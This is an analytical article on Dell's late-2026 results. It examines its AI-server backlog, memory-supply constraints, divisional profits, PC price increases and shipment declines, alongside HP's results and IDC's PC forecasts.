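Dell began the last quarter with a backlog of $95 billion, took $60.2 billion of orders and recorded $22.0 billion of revenue. That implies a closing backlog of $133.2 billion, $0.9 billion more than Dell reported. The same calculation for the summer quarter gives a figure $0.8 billion too high. Rounding may explain part of these gaps, and changed or cancelled orders may explain the rest. Even if the gaps were entirely due to cancellations, they would equal less than 2% of new orders. But if Dell subtracts cancellations before it reports its orders, they wouldn't show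 up in this calculation.

New orders were slightly lower in the autumn than in the summer, although Jeff Clarke said on the November call that AI-server demand was accelerating. Orders vary too much for one flat quarter to mean much. They fell by more than 25% in the spring and then more than doubled.

At the autumn rate of delivery, Dell would need about six quarters to clear its backlog. The figure was 5.8 quarters in July, so the implied wait barely changed over the next three months. The backlog grew by $37 billion in that time, but deliveries grew almost as fast, by 34%. Most of the lengthening had happened in the summer quarter, when orders jumped and revenue hardly moved.

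### How much has to wait until fiscal 2028

Dell expects $78 billion of AI-server revenue in fiscal 2027, up from its earlier forecast of $74 billion, according to the guidance tables that CBINEWS published. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves the fourth:

78 − 16.1 − 16.4 − 22.0 = $23.5 billion

Even if every server delivered in that quarter comes from the existing backlog, $108.8 billion of that backlog (132.3 − 23.5) will still be undelivered when fiscal 2028 starts at the end of January 2027. *Dell Earnings* (Haines, 2026) did the same calculation for the July backlog and got at least $53.5 billion, so the minimum doubled in three months. If Dell books another $60 billion of orders in the fourth quarter, it will start fiscal 2028 with a backlog of almost $170 billion.

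Most of the $4 billion that Dell added to its full-year forecast for AI-server revenue comes from a better third quarter than it had planned. In September it expected $19 billion in the third quarter, which left $22.5 billion of its full-year forecast for the fourth. It then delivered $3 billion more than planned in the third quarter. For the fourth, it now expects only $1 billion more than it did in September, which would be 7% more than it delivered in the third.

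A company with six quarters of orders would normally deliver faster if it could, so the small increase suggests that Dell is short of parts or that customers aren't ready. The forecast may also be cautious, since Dell beat its AI-server forecast by about 6% in the summer and 16% in the autumn. Beating the forecast by 16% again would bring fourth-quarter AI-server revenue to about $27 billion and still leave $105 billion of orders unfilled.

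### Is memory what holds deliveries back?

Clarke has been saying for most of the year that memory is the main constraint. In May he called it "the primary constraint" and expected to end the year with a meaningful backlog, Supply Chain Dive reported. In September the company described the constraint as "DRAM, DRAM, DRAM, followed by NAND, NAND, NAND", as Haines quoted it. On 24 November Clarke said demand for both kinds of memory was still "way ahead of the supply" (Burke, 2026, *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B*).

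Memory is one of several problems he has described. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the May call that pressure was greatest in CPUs, DRAM and NAND, followed by hard drives. By September the list also included optical components and power equipment, according to INDmoney, an Indian investment platform.

Clarke's ranking deserves weight because he runs Dell's supply chain, but it covers the whole company, and different parts limit AI racks and traditional servers. HBM reaches Dell inside finished accelerators, so when accelerators arrive late, the company may not know whether the cause is memory, packaging or NVIDIA's choice of which customers to supply. When Clarke lists DRAM among the parts Dell can't get, he probably means the conventional modules it buys directly.

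Dell has good reason to supply its AI racks with those modules first, because one missing batch can hold up a rack containing 72 accelerators. It can take memory from other products where the parts are compatible, and INDmoney reported that Dell had already moved some components from the weakening PC market to infrastructure. AI racks are therefore likely to be among the last Dell products to go without conventional DRAM.

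The CPU shortage also affects traditional servers more than AI servers, because NVIDIA's racks use its own processors, based on designs from the British company Arm, rather than the Intel and AMD chips in most traditional servers. Shrivastava reported that Dell was seeing more customers adopt Arm-based systems for large AI installations. Hard drives matter mainly for storage. Optical components, which carry data between racks, and power equipment are more plausible causes of delay, because an AI installation can't run without them, however much memory it has.

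The autumn results are also evidence against the claim that memory set a hard limit on AI deliveries. Dell beat its AI-server forecast by $3 billion in a quarter when, by its own account, the shortage was getting worse, so it must have obtained more parts than it had planned on. Deliveries might still have been higher with unlimited memory.

### How much of the backlog is actually late?

The age of the orders is a better guide to how much of the backlog a lack of parts could explain. Dell accepted $121.1 billion of orders between May and October. If it filled the oldest orders first, about 92% of the October backlog was less than six months old. Customers building data centres often order before they can install the machines, so many of these orders may not have been due yet.

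The next table estimates how much of the backlog would exist even if Dell could get every part on time. The estimate assumes that customers want each order delivered in equal quarterly installments, starting in the quarter after they place it.

| Delivery spread over | Backlog not yet due | Backlog overdue |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters | $91 billion | $42 billion |
| Three quarters | $109 billion | $23 billion |
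| Four quarters | $127 billion | $6 billion |

Real schedules are less regular, and some customers would take everything immediately. But if a year is typical, almost all of the backlog could exist without a shortage. According to Supply Chain Dive, Clarke said that Dell's largest customers were securing infrastructure even further ahead, through deals lasting three to five years, although it is unclear how much of that business Dell counts in the AI backlog.

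Customers' buildings could also cause delays. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* that Clarke told analysts Dell checks every order for access to capital, land and power, the quality of the end customer, and compliance with trade and export rules. Burke's account also includes checks on buildings and cooling. Clarke then said, "We have had no customers reschedule business."

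If he is right, unfinished data centres have not forced customers to postpone deliveries, so missing parts are a more likely reason for any late orders. But his answer also implies that at least some of the backlog is waiting for a delivery date the customer agreed to, because customers can only reschedule a delivery that has a date. And a customer with access to land and power in October may still have no finished building a year later.

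Memory is probably the most important part in short supply across Dell's server business, and a shortage of HBM limits the number of accelerators anyone can buy. Michael Dell also claimed that memory was limiting delivery of a $95 billion backlog, which is much harder to accept if he meant the whole backlog. Dell had booked $60.9 billion of orders in the three months to the end of July, the date of the backlog figure, and no supplier could have delivered most of those orders immediately.

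### How sales can set records in a shortage

Sales can grow quickly even while the gap between supply and demand widens. Dell delivered $5.6 billion more in AI servers in the autumn than in the summer, but it took new orders worth almost three times what it delivered. Higher prices also raise revenue, even if a company sells no more machines.

Dell has also been taking business from competitors. It says it gained more than ten percentage points of market share in traditional servers in two quarters. When parts are scarce, a large buyer can grow by getting more of them than its rivals, so Dell's sales can rise much faster than the industry's output.

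Record results are therefore good evidence that customers want servers and that Dell can get parts, but they do little to support Michael Dell's forecast that supply will be tighter in 2027. The company would also report records if supply were catching up fast. His forecast would have more support if Dell had missed its own quarterly forecast because it couldn't get enough memory.

Clarke said on the November call that the memory crunch "continues clearly into 2027", with prices rising more slowly than in 2026, and that he saw no sign of a fall in DRAM or NAND prices. He could be proved wrong about NAND within months if TrendForce's late-November forecast, reported by GeekRadar, is right.

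### Most of the profit comes from other products

The Infrastructure Solutions Group (ISG) earned an operating profit of $7.1 billion on revenue of $42.0 billion in the autumn quarter, about four times its profit a year earlier. Over the last four quarters, the division has produced 68% of Dell's revenue and 83% of its operating income, according to Burke. In fiscal 2024, when Dell began selling AI servers, those figures were 38% and 54%.

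The division's revenue, in billions of dollars, came from these products:

| Quarter | AI servers | Traditional servers and networking | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| Aug–Oct 2026 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 4.9 |

AI servers brought in more than half of the division's revenue but probably a much smaller share of its profit. In 2025 their operating margin was around 5%. At that rate they would have earned $1.1 billion in the autumn, and traditional servers, networking and storage would have earned the other $6.0 billion, at a margin of about 30%. Even if the AI-server margin has since risen to 10%, AI servers still earn less than a third of the division's profit.

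ISG's operating margin also rose from 10.5% in the spring to 17.0% in the autumn, while AI servers' share of its revenue fell only from 56% to 52%. That change in mix is too small to explain the improvement, so Dell must have earned more on its individual products, most likely traditional servers and storage, where it could raise prices and cut discounts. In February, Clarke had described Dell's priorities as "First secure supply, next price to protect our margin rates," according to CRN's *Dell COO Jeff Clarke*.

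At a 5% margin, the entire $132.3 billion AI backlog would produce about $6.6 billion of operating profit, less than ISG earned in the autumn quarter. The backlog matters for Dell's growth, but the shortage has probably added more to its profits by letting it charge more for ordinary equipment.

Revenue from traditional servers and networking rose 235% to $15.0 billion. Clarke attributed the increase to customers replacing old machines, freeing up power and space in data centres, meeting stricter security requirements and running AI software on CPUs. 杨 reported that CPU servers for AI inference (running a trained model) are the fastest-growing part of the business and sell for about twice the average price of a traditional corporate server.

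Shrivastava said volume led the growth in the spring, but Clarke said in September that shipments of traditional servers were still falling. Both could be true if Clarke meant the whole market, because Dell was taking a larger share of it. Shrivastava could also have meant computing power by "volume", since one new server replaces several old ones.

Rising memory costs make it hard to tell how much of Dell's hardware revenue growth comes from selling more or better equipment and how much comes from higher prices. 半导体行业观察's *天下苦DRAM久矣* (2026), from a Chinese semiconductor site, estimates that DRAM rose from about 50% of a server's cost in 2023 to an average of 75% in mid-2026. If the other parts cost the same as before, the server's total cost doubled. If Dell also kept the same percentage margin, the traditional equipment it sold for $4.5 billion in autumn 2025 would have brought in about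 $9 billion a year later. The other $6 billion would have come from selling more or better equipment.

But the site's range for 2026 is 60% to 90%. At 60%, the cost of a server rises only 25%, while at 90% it rises fivefold, more than enough to account for all of Dell's growth. The calculation also assumes that networking equipment contains as much memory as a server. It makes a large price effect likely but doesn't establish its size.

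Some customers have also bought early. According to Shrivastava, Dell's managers cited both early purchases and the replacement of ageing equipment when they explained their spring results. Antonio Neri, the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said on 1 June that his company had seen no early buying and saw no "cliff" ahead. Dell's account is more believable because it goes against the company's interest in presenting the demand as lasting.

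Storage revenue rose 24% from a year earlier to $4.9 billion, but was about the same as in the summer. Dell says the storage products it designs itself have outgrown the market for six quarters and carry higher margins. These systems need NAND flash and hard drives, which are both scarce, so a lack of parts may have limited storage sales too. If NAND prices fall in 2027, storage should be the first part of ISG to benefit, though customers will also expect lower prices.

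### Who loses if customers cancel or memory gets cheaper

The more a customer has to pay to cancel an order, the more the backlog protects Dell. In the exchanges Burke and Wheatley reported, Clarke described the checks Dell makes before it accepts an order, but not deposits or cancellation charges. Those checks also reflect conditions on the day of the order, so a neocloud that has financing in October 2026 could lose it by the time its racks are ready.

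If a customer cancels an order before Dell has bought the parts, Dell loses mainly the expected profit, which would be $250 million on a $5 billion order with a 5% margin. If Dell has already bought, say, $4.5 billion of parts, it has to find another buyer. This should be easy while other customers are waiting. In a glut, a 10% fall in the parts' value would cost Dell $450 million, almost twice the expected profit.

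If memory prices fall, Dell gains on orders for which it has agreed a fixed price but not yet bought the memory, unless the customer insists on a new price. If Dell has already bought the memory for a firm order, the customer bears the loss by paying more than the market price. Dell is most exposed on memory it holds without a firm order, and on any long-term supply agreement that obliges it to keep buying above the market price. The HBM in an AI rack is different because NVIDIA sets the price of the accelerator that contains it.

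Dell has mostly protected itself against price changes before a customer orders. In January 2026 it changed tens of thousands of open PC quotes in one day, and Clarke said its quotes were valid for the shortest time ever, CIO Dive reported. Once an order is in the backlog, Dell depends on the contract, the customer's finances and having bought the parts at the right time.

A drop in AI spending would probably lead customers to cancel orders and memory prices to fall at the same time, so Dell would lose sales while its $29.4 billion of inventory lost value. Memory makers with take-or-pay contracts would be better protected, as long as their customers could still pay. Dell also has limited room to absorb a large loss. 24/7 Wall St. noted that Dell has $31.2 billion of long-term debt and that its liabilities exceed its assets. In the autumn quarter, Dell returned $4.9 billion to shareholders,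 more than the $4.5 billion of cash its operations generated.

Dell's shares rose only slightly after the November results, even though adjusted earnings were $9.45 a share and analysts had expected $6.76. The shares fell 11% during trading on 24 November, before the company published its figures, and rose more than 3% afterwards, Wheatley reported. Burke put the rise at 4%, to $299.

*Dell AI Server Momentum Accelerates With Record $60.9B In Q2 AI Orders* (Burke, 2026) reports that the shares traded at $453.99 after the previous results, on 1 September. They then fell by about a third, to $299, while the backlog grew by 39%. That price was only about ten times the adjusted earnings per share that Dell expects for fiscal 2027, which is low for a company whose profits have almost tripled in a year. Investors seem to doubt that Dell can keep earning this much, even with more than a year of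 orders waiting.

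## What the shortage does to Dell's PC business

Dell's PC division, the Client Solutions Group (CSG), had revenue of $12.9 billion in the quarter to 30 October 2026, 3% more than a year earlier. Its operating profit fell 6% to $704 million, Dell Technologies reported. CSG's share of the company's revenue dropped from almost half to less than a quarter because revenue from AI servers grew much faster.

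Business customers bought $11.3 billion of CSG's products, up 6%, while consumer sales fell 15% to $1.6 billion, according to 凤凰网's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026). The consumer decline probably has other causes besides the shortage, because Dell had already reported a 7% fall for the same quarter of 2025, before it raised PC prices.

Dell's PC division, CSG, had an operating margin of about 5.5%, down from 6.0% a year earlier. The server and storage division, ISG, had a margin of 17.0%. CSG earned 9% of the two divisions' combined profit, down from 30% a year earlier.

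### Why PCs suffer more than servers

*HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that memory rose from 15% to 40% of the cost of a PC's parts in a year. If the parts used to cost $100, including $15 for memory, and the cost of the other parts stayed at $85, that $85 would now be 60% of a total of about $142. Memory would account for the other $57, or 3.8 times its earlier cost, which is close to the roughly fourfold rise in DRAM contract prices. The parts as a whole would cost 42% more.

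PCs do worse than servers because their buyers can more easily wait. Someone with a working laptop can keep it for another year, but a company that needs a server to run its business will usually pay. Memory's share of the cost can't explain the difference, because DRAM makes up an even larger share of a server's cost, about 75% on one Chinese estimate.

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave many companies a deadline for replacing their PCs. HP's executives say this wave of purchases is now winding down (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). Customers who haven't yet replaced their PCs have less reason to hurry.

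The shortage affects cheap PCs most because a rise in memory prices adds the same dollar amount to any machine with the same chips. If the price of 16 GB of memory rises from $50 to $200, a maker that passes on only the increase has to charge $650 for a $500 laptop, or 30% more. A $1,500 laptop with the same memory goes up by 10%.

PC makers also have a reason to put scarce chips into their more expensive models, which earn more profit per gigabyte. IDC expects them to keep doing this to protect their margins, "decapitating" the low end of the market, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

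### Dell's price increases

Dell raised PC prices by 15% to 20% at the end of 2025, IT之家 reported in its October article on the Michael Dell interview. The site did not attribute the claim to the company.

Dell raised prices again in 2026, including in January, when it repriced open PC quotes. Its executives have confirmed repeated price increases, but the 15% to 20% figure still comes from an unattributed report.

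The evidence for an increase in monitor prices is weaker. IT之家 reported as a rumour that Dell would raise them in October 2026, and gave no amount. Monitors contain very little memory, so an increase would mostly reflect other costs or an attempt to make up for thin profits on the PCs sold with them.

### How many fewer PCs did Dell sell?

If CSG's prices rose 15%, customers bought the same mix of models as before and revenue grew 3%, then Dell sold about 10% fewer PCs than a year earlier (1.03 ÷ 1.15 = 0.90). If prices rose 20%, it sold about 14% fewer. The quarter to October 2025 is a suitable comparison because it ended before the reported price increase.

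The published shipment figures show a much larger fall. The table gives IDC's July to September estimates in millions of PCs, taken from IT之家's *IDC报告2026Q3全球PC出货量* (2026).

| Maker | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 19.3 | 14.9 | −22.6% |
| HP | 15.0 | 10.3 | −30.9% |
| Dell | 10.1 | 7.6 | −25.0% |
| Apple | 6.7 | 5.9 | −11.3% |
| ASUS | 6.0 | 5.5 | −8.6% |
| All makers | 78.5 | 62.7 | −20.1% |

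IDC's quarter starts and ends a month before Dell's, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. HP's financial quarter also ran from August to October, and HP reported a 29% fall in units, close to IDC's figure for July to September.

Dividing CSG's revenue by IDC's shipment figures gives about $1,240 per PC in 2025 and $1,700 in 2026, an increase of 37%. Both amounts include CSG's sales of monitors, accessories and services, so they aren't actual PC prices. But the increase is about twice the reported price increase of 15% to 20%, so either Dell's prices rose much further in 2026 or its customers moved to more expensive models.

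The shift from consumers to businesses explains little of the rise in average revenue per PC. If a consumer PC brings in half as much as a business PC, the shift alone would have raised the average by only 2% or 3%. The rest, about 34%, must come from higher prices and better-equipped machines within each group. If average revenue per PC rose by the same percentage in both groups, Dell sold about a fifth fewer PCs to businesses and over a third fewer to consumers.

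Memory costs alone could justify the 15% to 20% increase. If parts make up 80% of a PC's price and Dell's costs rose like those in Ehsan's report, a $1,000 PC would need to sell for about $1,330 just to cover the more expensive memory. The increase was probably the first of several.

On these estimates, Dell's operating profit per PC rose from about $74 to $93 even though its margin fell, which suggests that Dell raised prices by only slightly more than its costs rose.

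The shipment figures also count against Michael Dell's statement in September that tighter supply would help his company against its competitors. That may be true of servers, but Dell's share of PC shipments fell from 12.9% to 12.1%. Lenovo, HP and Dell together lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, although all three are large customers of the memory makers. Dell may have given up some of its share by choosing not to chase sales of cheap machines that earned it almost nothing.

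### HP's results on the same day

HP also published its results on 24 November, for a quarter that ended one day after Dell's. The table compares the two PC businesses. HP's sales and shipments come from Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026), and its margins from 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026).

| | Dell | HP |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.9 billion (+3%) | $11.8 billion (+14%) |
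| Sales to businesses | +6% | +23% |
| Sales to consumers | −15% | −7% |
| PCs shipped | −25% (IDC, July–September) | −29% |
| Revenue per PC (calculated) | +37% | +61% |
| Operating margin, a year earlier | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Operating margin, autumn 2026 | 5.5% | 3.0% |

HP's sales grew much faster than Dell's, but HP's PC profit fell about 40%, from roughly $600 million to $350 million. HP's companywide adjusted earnings were 83 cents a share, including 15 cents from a one-time tariff refund. Without the refund, they would have been 68 cents, 27% lower than a year earlier.

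HP's revenue per PC rose by 61%, so low prices alone can't explain its lost margin. The increase is more than memory costs alone would explain, so HP must also have sold a larger share of expensive machines. AI PCs, which have a processor designed to run AI models on the machine itself, made up nearly 60% of its shipments. Dell may have paid less for memory or turned down low-profit sales that HP accepted, but the published results don't show which.

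High prices and customers having already bought are more likely than a lack of parts to be the main reasons PC shipments fell at Dell and HP. Dell has moved some components from PCs to servers, according to INDmoney, which could have left it with too few to build the PCs that customers wanted. But HP's PC shipments fell even further, and HP has sold no servers since it split from Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2015.

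HP expects the pressure to last. Its chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, said the company's profit forecast for the year to October 2027 prudently reflects continued problems with costs and demand, 24/7 Wall St. reported. HP sees growing demand from customers who want to run AI on their own machines, but those customers need plenty of memory, so HP can't easily cut costs by giving them less.

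### Early buying and the forecast for 2027

Shipments fell so sharply partly because manufacturers and dealers had stocked up. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that they bought heavily early in the year to get ahead of price increases, then spent the third quarter selling that stock. Shipments had fallen only 3.8% in the second quarter. The research firm Omdia found a similar pattern, with third-quarter shipments down 21.2% as the early buying faded (*Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026)).

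Shipment figures exaggerate such swings because they count PCs when manufacturers send them out, which can be months before anyone buys them. If a dealer that sells 100 PCs every quarter orders 130 in the spring to avoid a price increase, it needs only 70 in the summer. Shipments to the dealer then fall by 46%, although its customers buy as many PCs as before.

Excess stock should affect sales for only a few quarters. Jitesh Ubrani, a research director at IDC, said dealers' worries about unsold PCs could lead to promotions and some short-term relief for consumers, but he did not expect prices "anywhere near" those of a year earlier. Some PCs could therefore be cheaper for a short time in early 2027 while memory is still getting scarcer.

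Early purchases by PC users have a longer effect. A company that replaces its laptops in 2026 instead of 2027, and keeps them for four years, won't buy again until 2030. These purchases matter more to Dell than dealers' stocks do, because it sells many of its PCs directly to businesses. The first half of 2027 will also look especially weak in year-on-year comparisons, because early buying inflated sales in the first half of 2026.

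IDC now expects PC shipments to fall about 23.5% from 2025 to 2027, double the decline it forecast in February. At that time, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall 11.3% in 2026 and stay flat in 2027. Its latest forecast, as TechSpot reports it, is a fall of 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million PCs, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest total since 2005.

IDC's forecast for 2026 implies a very poor fourth quarter. It puts PC shipments about 41 million below their 2025 level. Shipments did not fall in the first quarter, and the second and third quarters together account for less than 19 million of the decline. If IDC counts PCs the same way in its forecast and its quarterly figures, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be at least 22 million lower than a year earlier, compared with a drop of 15.8 million in the third quarter. Most of the fourth quarter falls in Dell's current financial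 quarter.

Spending on PCs may hold up better than unit sales. In the spring, IDC expected the market's value to rise 1.6% in 2026, to $274 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*. With 11.3% fewer machines, that implied an average price about 15% higher. Revenue per PC at Dell and HP has since risen much more than that, which helps explain how both companies increased their PC revenue while selling far fewer machines.

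### If 2027 is worse

A tighter memory market in 2027 would raise PC prices further, though probably by less than in 2026. Based on TrendForce's mid-November figures, DRAM contract prices will average about 28% more in 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. If memory made up 40% of the cost of a PC's parts in that quarter, the total parts cost would rise by about 11%, compared with 42% over the past year. TrendForce now expects NAND flash to get cheaper, which would offset some of that increase. Michael Dell's forecast was about supply, so slower price rises would not contradict it.

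Manufacturers can also hide part of the increase by fitting less memory. At the beginning of 2026, IDC expected basic PCs to come with noticeably less memory and storage, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. At $200 for 16 GB, a laptop maker saves $100 by fitting only 8 GB, which is a fifth of the price of a machine that used to sell for $500. Buyers often can't add memory later, because many thin laptops have the chips soldered to the main board.

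Some of the cheapest models may disappear. iTiger reports that IDC thought some manufacturers might leave the lowest price ranges because their profits there were too thin to absorb such large cost increases. Dell could do so without losing much revenue, as all its consumer sales bring in only about 3% of the total. Families and schools that depend on cheap PCs would have to pay more, buy used machines or keep their old ones.

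IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, earlier than Michael Dell expects significant new capacity. But it expects much of the additional memory to go to AI and server customers first, and PC shipments to rise by only 4.0% that year, according to TechSpot. That would leave shipments about 20% below their 2025 level.

*Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports analysts' view that a fall in AI spending would not necessarily bring PC sales back either. This view seems too pessimistic about prices, because memory makers could move wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM. It is more plausible about sales, because companies that replaced their PCs early wouldn't need new ones just because memory got cheaper, and an AI slump could weaken the wider economy.

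The harm to Dell's own customers would depend partly on its contracts with memory makers. It is unclear from the October reports how far Dell's long-term supply agreements and its practice of buying memory late cover consumer PCs. If the agreements cover only servers and business PCs, Dell would have to buy memory for its consumer models in the part of the market where supply is tightest, and it would have little financial reason to outbid other buyers.
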